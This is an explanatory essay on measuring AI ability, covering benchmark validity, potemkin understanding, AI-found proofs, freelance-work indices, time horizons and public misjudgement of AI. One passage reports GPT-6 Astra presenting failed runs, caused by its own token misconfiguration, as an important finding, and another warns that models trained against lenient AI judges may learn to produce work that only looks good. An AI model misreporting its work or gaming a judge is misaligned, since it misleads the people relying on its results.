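*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. The review searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper and found at least one weakness in almost all of them.

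| What the review found | What Bean and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| 22% did not define the ability they tested, and almost half of the definitions given were contested | Define the ability precisely and test its parts separately |
| 21% required answers in a special format, which can be difficult in itself | Test the formatting skill separately |
| At least 27% chose some questions because they were easy to obtain | Sample questions from a clearly defined range of tasks |
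| 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks | Explain the changes and compare scores on the old and new versions |
| Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | Report how uncertain each score is |
| Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | Explain why the tasks represent the ability |

They also advise benchmark designers to keep some questions secret and to study the mistakes models make. For instance, if models fail a mathematics benchmark mainly because they misread the instructions, the benchmark is partly measuring reading comprehension.

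These faults can make scores too low, as when a strict format hides ability, but they can also make scores too high. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more justification for treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

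Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. One social bias test's rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias tests.

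Given this study, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is better evidence that a model is strong in general than that it is strong in reasoning in particular. The study does not prove that the benchmarks measure a single ability, because larger and better-trained models may improve at reasoning and knowledge together, just as children's feet and vocabularies both grow with age.

### Potemkin understanding

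Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define and write haikus incorrectly, so a few questions reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same questions are a valid test for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

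They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.

A model has "Potemkin understanding" of a concept when it passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind the façades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

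Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, as an initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly, and calculated a "potemkin rate" for each task.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
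|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it twice the share of wrong answers. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time, not 55%.

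Models also contradicted themselves. GPT-4o wrote examples and counterexamples of concepts, then judged in separate conversations which each one was. In about 32% of cases, it labelled its own example a counterexample or the reverse. The figure was under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

#### Don't people do this too?

Many people can define iambic pentameter and still write lines that don't scan. People also break rules of probability that they would accept if somebody stated them. *Deflating Deflationism* mentions the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Psychologists do not conclude from this that people can't judge probabilities.

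Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make, but they support this only with examples. They didn't give the tasks to people, so the human potemkin rate is unknown. Under their definition, taken literally, a single careless mistake outside the keystone is also enough for potemkin understanding, even if the model has the underlying competence. Some errors may come from how models read text, since a model that receives tokens has no direct access to the sounds that make words rhyme.

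Their more modest claim, that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, holds despite these objections. Textbooks and websites are full of definitions, and a model can learn to give a good one without learning to use the concept, so a tester should also ask for new examples. Adding correctly classified examples to the keystone improved its predictions only a little, which suggests that testing understanding takes more than a handful of questions.

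Newer models still show a related gap, but it shrinks when they reason before answering. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to judge whether answers were acceptable and to list all the acceptable ones. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged answers well but left acceptable ones out of their lists. With reasoning on, the gap closed for GPT-5.1 on one type of task and nearly closed for Opus. At least some of the inconsistency therefore came from too little computation rather than a missing concept.

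### The debate over understanding

Researchers disagree about whether a language model could understand anything. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language technology researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

People who believe that models understand language usually point to what the models can do. Their opponents argue that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. In their view, people know what a tickle is because they have felt one, while a model has learned only how the word relates to other words.

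In 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer raised the possibility that very large AI models could find hidden patterns in any test and pass it without humanlike understanding. They suggest that human understanding depends on concepts, which are compact mental models of how things work and what causes what. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, explains the planets' movements with far fewer assumptions than the ancient system of circles upon circles. Such concepts let people deal with new situations and work out what would happen if something were different. They wrote that AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks".

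One way to test whether a model has learned a concept is to change a familiar rule. Ananya describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100. It did better than chance on such sums, but far worse than in base 10. The model had learned more than a list of sums, but its skill depended heavily on working in base 10. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9.

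Studies of models' internal workings have found both general methods and shortcuts. Nanda's small network learned a method of addition that worked on new sums, while Claude 3.5 Haiku added by combining a rough estimate with a memorised table. Whether the same model understands may therefore vary from task to task.

#### The case against benchmarks

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that rising benchmark scores tell us little about general ability:

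1. Developers design models to score well on benchmarks, which makes the scores less informative. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.
2. A task that requires intelligence from people may not require it from a machine. Chess programs are the classic example.
3. Models often fail when researchers change a task in ways that should not matter. GPT-4 scored 65% on a set of public physics questions, but 26% on newly generated ones.
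4. High scores are therefore not reliable evidence that a model will do well on other tasks.

Fodor also doubted that reasoning models had solved these problems. OpenAI had announced high scores for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems, but the company had helped fund the benchmark and had access to at least some of the solutions. The answers were also numbers, so a model could get one right through bad reasoning. Fodor expected reasoning models to keep relying on superficial patterns, and wanted independent tests on new problems before accepting the claimed progress.

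His warning about benchmarks has held up well, but his doubts about reasoning models have not held up well, at least in mathematics. Bean et al. and Desai et al. give further reasons for the warning about benchmarks.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Pfungst exposed Hans with questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so a model cannot have memorised it. Block's look-up machine would fail on such a problem, because its programmers could not have stored a proof they didn't have.

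On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution is a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

Two months later, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day. The theorem shows that, on most random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

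Computers have checked both proofs. A proof checker such as Lean, which certified the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. This answers Fodor's objection to FrontierMath, because a lucky final answer would not pass. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Experts have also gone through the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and understood it, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* by Scott Aaronson (November 2026), one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after.

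#### Did somebody supply the idea?

The Navier–Stokes result has raised a question similar to the one about Hans. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster claims, Live Science reports, that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

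Public evidence does not settle who is right. If the idea did come from Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI's system deserves less credit for finding a route to the solution. But the agents would still have had to work out every detail to turn a promising method into a complete proof, whereas Hans did none of the arithmetic. The dispute doesn't concern the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which another company's model produced.

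#### What the proofs establish

The proofs show that these systems can do original mathematics at a very high level, because nobody produces a long, valid proof of a famous conjecture by chance. Mitchell and Krakauer's description of AI as having only limited sparks of general reasoning is therefore out of date for mathematics.

The ability belongs to the whole system, including the harness and a lot of computation. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of continuous running time, so we can't infer from the result what one agent would do in a single reply. We also can't infer from a few successes how many other problems the systems tried and failed to solve. The systems could discard their mistakes because a computer can check a proof, but doing this is much harder in most paid work.

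Whether the systems understand their proofs depends on what "understand" means. If it requires experience of the world or a conscious grasp of ideas, no proof can settle the question. Fodor could also point out that he had listed automated theorem proving among the tasks machines can do without general intelligence. But it would be odd to call the systems' methods a shortcut, because a shortcut gets the right answer without doing the work the test was meant to measure, and the work here was to find a valid proof.

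If understanding means being able to use an idea, researchers can test for it. They could ask a system which step of its proof fails when they weaken an assumption, whether the method works for a related equation, or why a simpler approach would not have worked. A mathematician who understood the proof could answer many such questions. If the variations were new, the system could not answer by repeating stored answers.

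## Why can a model solve research problems and fail at ordinary work?

AI systems that prove famous conjectures still fail at much of the work people do for a living. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics. But the model completed to a professional standard only about 21% of a set of freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing, but the model failed more than half of the same freelance projects. Researchers call this pattern uneven abilities, or jagged intelligence.

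In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described an older version of this pattern. Computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that perception and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and although it feels difficult to us, it may need far less computation.

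A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. But Moravec's paradox doesn't fit language models perfectly, since early ones wrote fluent prose while getting simple sums wrong. A model's performance also depends on what it was trained to do.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents mostly on projects that freelancers had completed for clients. They started from the 64 categories of work on the freelancing website Upwork, and left out work that needs physical labour or contact with the client, work whose results take a long time to appear, and anything reviewers couldn't inspect in a web browser. They bought samples of past work from freelancers for an average of $41 each, and added some projects from elsewhere.

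The final set has 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 29 hours per project on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

Three people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The table combines their results with later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

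| Results published | AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better test conditions explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had only one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But the best score was still about 4% after an earlier round of improvements, and Fable 5.2 scored more than twice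 as high as Fable 5.1, so the models themselves must have improved a lot.

The index doesn't represent all remote work. Because reviewers must be able to see or hear the result, it leans towards multimedia and leaves out back-end programming, which suits current models. It also leaves out tutoring and project management, which may suit them less. OpenAI's GDPval tests office tasks, mostly research and writing. Like the index, it measures the share of tasks on which the AI's work equals or beats a professional's. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the index.

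The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round, but two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Judging will get harder as the work improves, because more projects will be close to the standard.

### Why the same model is strong and weak

#### Rewards need checkable answers

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as it can with proofs and code. No program can reliably tell whether a ring is elegant. People can judge this, but they are slow and expensive.

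AI judges are cheaper than human ones, but they can accept far too much work. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. A model trained to satisfy such a judge might learn to produce work that only looks good.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found the pattern this explanation predicts. They gave models real tasks from their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and judged the results by the standards they apply to staff. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow but included so much that the message was hard to see.

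#### Perception

Many projects require the worker to look at or listen to the result and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't do this. In some architectural projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model that didn't match it. The AI judge has the same weakness, because detecting the mismatch requires opening and inspecting the 3D file.

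Getting better at reading images probably isn't enough on its own for a model to complete freelance projects. In Anthropic's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on reading charts, close to Fable 5.2's 73.4%, but completed only half as many freelance projects. Reading a chart is also easier than operating design software and noticing what looks wrong.

#### Context and memory

An employee who has been at a company for three years knows who reads the reports and what went wrong last time. A model usually starts a task with only its training, the prompt, and whatever files or notes the harness provides. Its weights don't change as it works, so it doesn't learn from experience as an employee does unless somebody stores the lessons and gives them back to it.

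Missing context can explain few of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, because the brief and files contain everything the worker needs. Missing context matters more in an ordinary job. Brand and Burnham note that tests like this leave out a company's policies, processes and strategy, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replace an employee.

#### Errors that add up

Small error rates add up over a long task, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability per step, that rises to about 90%.

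The chance of completing a task falls below one half when the task is longer than ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. That limit is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

In most real work, a mistake ruins the result only if nobody fixes it. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten, does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable at each step. This is why a second agent that criticises the work can help so much. It is also one reason models do so well at formal proofs, where a proof checker catches every invalid step.

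Models often miss their own mistakes when they have no such checker. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

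In March 2025, METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about an hour and found that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was over ten hours, though this was very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days, but that is how long the model spends working, so it isn't comparable with a time horizon.

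A model with a ten-hour horizon fails half of all ten-hour tasks, so someone can't hand it ten hours of work and rely on the result. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, it would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, and at least 99% only on tasks of less than nine minutes.

The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This is roughly true of programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. We therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software to predict how long a freelance project a model could complete. The flat success rates also suggest that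 accumulating errors were not the main reason the models failed, although human hours are only a rough measure of how many steps a model has to take.

### Many abilities in one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

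expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model gets a high value for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. This sounds circular, but chess ratings work in much the same way, since a player's rating depends on the ratings of the people they beat.

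For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 12% for a model at 130, 50% for one at 150 and 88% for one at 170.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, two models fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-5 is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but because the units are arbitrary, this doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

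The formula implies that the model with the higher capability does better on every benchmark, but this isn't always true. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported early overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, while others are the reverse, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty fits both. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four separate abilities for each model and each group of people.

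The index is also weak evidence of abilities that its benchmarks don't test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks at Epoch, and none met the standard for an employee.

### Are the weak points permanent?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026) that this unevenness reflects a basic difference between models and people.

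1. A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones. Models aren't consistent in this way, so their success on one task is a poor guide to the next.
2. The inconsistency probably comes from how they learn. People explore the world with bodies, desires and a stake in what happens, while models learn mainly by predicting text.
3. Benchmarks can hide the problem, because a high score may come from contamination or a shortcut. One network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.
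4. Jobs are more than collections of separate tasks. Workers have to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when something changes.
5. High benchmark scores are therefore weak grounds for predicting that AI will take over people's jobs.

Models are improving quickly at the tasks they do badly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. On a test of simulated robotics, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. These tests involve seeing, designing and moving, where a lack of bodily experience should matter most, so the improvement is evidence against the idea that learning from text severely limits what a model can do.

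Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses are now lapses of taste and judgement rather than simple errors. When he asked Fable 5.2 to turn a famously difficult literature course from 1941 into an enjoyable website, its first version was accurate but joyless, and its next included a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

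This reply is a strong argument against the claim that the failures are permanent, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's first point. The scores could have risen because the models now generalise better, or because developers trained them on more of the tasks they used to fail. In the second case, the models would still be weak at tasks nobody had thought to train them on. Success at unfamiliar tasks would help settle the question. Mollick reports that Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard into a games console, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. But this is a single anecdote about programming, one of the models' strongest subjects.

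Her point about jobs also stands, because the index contains only self-contained projects.

### Why economic effects are a poor gauge of ability

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Models improved greatly over the same period, so either the improvement was less useful than it looked or profits are a poor measure of it.

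One reason to suspect the measure is that work often has no value until it is nearly right. The best models in Epoch's October test met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes two. If the attempt fails, the person starts again from nothing. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

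2 + 10 × (1 − p) hours.

Using the AI saves time only if its success rate, p, is above 20%. At Fable 5's rate of 15.8%, the job takes 10.4 hours, which is longer than it would take without AI. At GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%, the AI saves five minutes, and at Fable 5.2's 41.3%, it saves more than two hours. Success rates could therefore rise eightfold, from 2.5% to 20.8%, with almost no economic effect, and the next doubling could have a large effect. In practice the change would be more gradual, because people can often use part of a failed attempt.

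Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch has already removed chart-making from its test and partly automated it in its daily work.

Companies also need time to adopt a new tool and reorganise around it. Electric motors brought large gains in factories only decades after they became available, when owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work to suit them. A survey published in August 2026 can't reflect a model released in November, and it may mostly reflect older models that staff use for a few isolated tasks. The question about profit is also crude. A company that saves money with AI may pass the savings on to its customers instead of keeping them as profit. And if a company already reported a small effect, the 37% stays the same even if that effect grows tenfold.

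Employment can be misleading in the same way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. Mitchell notes that ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. The shortage shows that the forecast about jobs was wrong, but it isn't a measure of how well AI reads scans. To measure that, researchers have to give the same scans to AI systems and radiologists and compare their diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

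## Why do people who use AI or read about it misjudge it?

Few people can test an AI system against professionals, so most judge AI by the chatbot they last tried, the articles they have read and the AI mistakes their friends have shared. All of these can make AI look weaker than it is. But a chatbot's fluent writing can make it look more capable than it is, and people who feel they are working faster with it may overestimate how useful it is.

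### Free versions and old models

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that there was a growing gap in how people understood AI. Many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and let it shape their opinion of AI. They laughed at its mistakes and shared videos of its voice mode getting simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash. Other people paid for coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code and used them at work in programming, mathematics or research. They watched an agent spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Karpathy thinks both groups are right about what they have seen, so they talk past each other.

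Paying for a better model doesn't fully close this gap. The largest recent gains have been in technical work, where a program can often check the answer and business customers pay the most. Someone who asks the best model for help with a letter may notice little improvement.

Users also can't easily tell which model they are talking to. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that people expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. But ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as the end of its training data, and Willison concluded that it ran on a much older and weaker model from the time of GPT-4o.

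Karpathy based his account on what he saw on social media, not on a survey. Axios' *The three realities of AI* gives it some support, citing a finding by Anthropic that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may explain this, but people for whom AI works well are also more likely to keep using it. Not everyone who avoids AI underestimates it, since Axios also describes "resisters" who understand AI and want no part of it.

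People who use coding agents can make the opposite mistake and overestimate AI, because they see it at its best. Its success with code is weak evidence that it can design a ring or run a project.

People may also see a system do well and still undervalue it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which people became reluctant to use an algorithm's forecasts after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In experiments from 2019, people discounted algorithms' advice on tasks they considered subjective, even though the algorithms often did better than humans. These experiments predate today's chatbots, and people may react differently to those.

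### Outdated research

People who rely on published research face a similar problem. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. Nearly all the papers were published between January 2022 and early April 2026. They used a language model to extract details from the abstracts, and from the full text of about a quarter of the papers. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing.

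The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. This is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by about four points a year. In early 2026, the strongest model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, and then tried other assumptions.

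| Test date, if the paper doesn't state it | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a date | 3.52 |

The median paper lags behind in every row, but by much less when the test date is known. The 746 papers may not be typical, since researchers who report their test dates may also choose their models more carefully. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counts as GPT-3.5, an early version. Assigning the version by date instead reduces the median gap to about nine points.

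Readers face a larger gap than the researchers did, because developers release better models while a paper awaits publication. In April 2023, the average newly published paper was 7.6 points behind that month's best model. By April 2026, it was 22.5 points behind.

A paper about an old model can mislead readers if it doesn't make clear what it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and this has become more common. They imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads the article can't tell how limited the test was. Even the full paper may leave out these details. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% of those with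 full text available said whether it was on.

Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a study's conclusions can be right even if it tested a model behind the frontier. They didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. Some researchers may also have good reason to test a cheap model, such as when a hospital uses it.

The audit also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, so it doesn't support the suspicion that critics of AI choose weak models to test. But old positive results can also understate what AI can do. A study that found an early model "promising" as a tutor is little evidence of how well a current one teaches.

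### The AI effect

Even people who follow the latest results may discount them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide it doesn't once a machine succeeds.

According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), people considered chess a good measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves. The Turing test similarly lost its status as the gold standard when language models began to pass it. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) explains that arithmetic had already become less important in intelligence tests after calculating machines spread.

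Turing had expected this reaction. He wrote that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* suggests that this is one reason he wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines.

It can be reasonable to change one's mind about whether a task is a good test of intelligence. Chess seemed to be one because people need memory, planning and concentration to play it well. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and showed that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that new tests may reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is. It also suggests that people are reluctant to call Deep Blue intelligent mainly because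 it was so specialised, and less because it relied on brute force.

The AI effect is a bias when people hold machines to a standard they would not apply to each other. Someone who dismisses an AI's proof because the system tried thousands of approaches needs a reason for still giving credit to a mathematician who tries twenty.

A good way to tell learning from bias is to ask what an objection implies the machine can't do. "Deep Blue only searches through chess positions" correctly implies that it can't write a letter, but "Language models only repeat their training data" wrongly implies that they can't prove a conjecture nobody has proved before. An objection that doesn't imply any failure may still be about the meaning of "intelligence", but it doesn't help us judge what the machine can do.

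People can agree that chess doesn't require intelligence and still recognise that computers play it better than any person. They underestimate AI if they stop counting each task once machines master it, and then conclude from the remaining tasks that machines can't do much.

### Fluent and confident answers

The ELIZA effect is named after Weizenbaum's simple chatbot. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes the effect as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, such as intelligence or consciousness, to systems that imitate human expression well enough.

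ELIZA's replies had almost no ability behind them. Current models have a great deal of ability, but their fluency is a poor guide to which of their answers are right. People who don't know a subject often hesitate or misuse its vocabulary, while a model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 participants read questions along with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

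The participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So the probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

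In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them spot mistakes. Participants did trust an answer less if it began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, and found that people judged those answers more accurately.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much people overrate AI in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Someone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. But people's difficulty in spotting mistakes depends less on the models' accuracy, and may get worse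 if the remaining mistakes are subtler.

### Misjudged time savings

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,691 participants in total, on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a short thank-you message. In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take with and without AI. Then 1,001 people, including some of those 600, did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window.

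| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they expected. AI saved so little time that the saving may have been due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower.

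This mistake is more about usefulness than ability. GPT-4o can add two numbers almost instantly, but people spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing their prompts and then had to read the replies. The result doesn't apply to long tasks, where a minute of typing may save hours of work.

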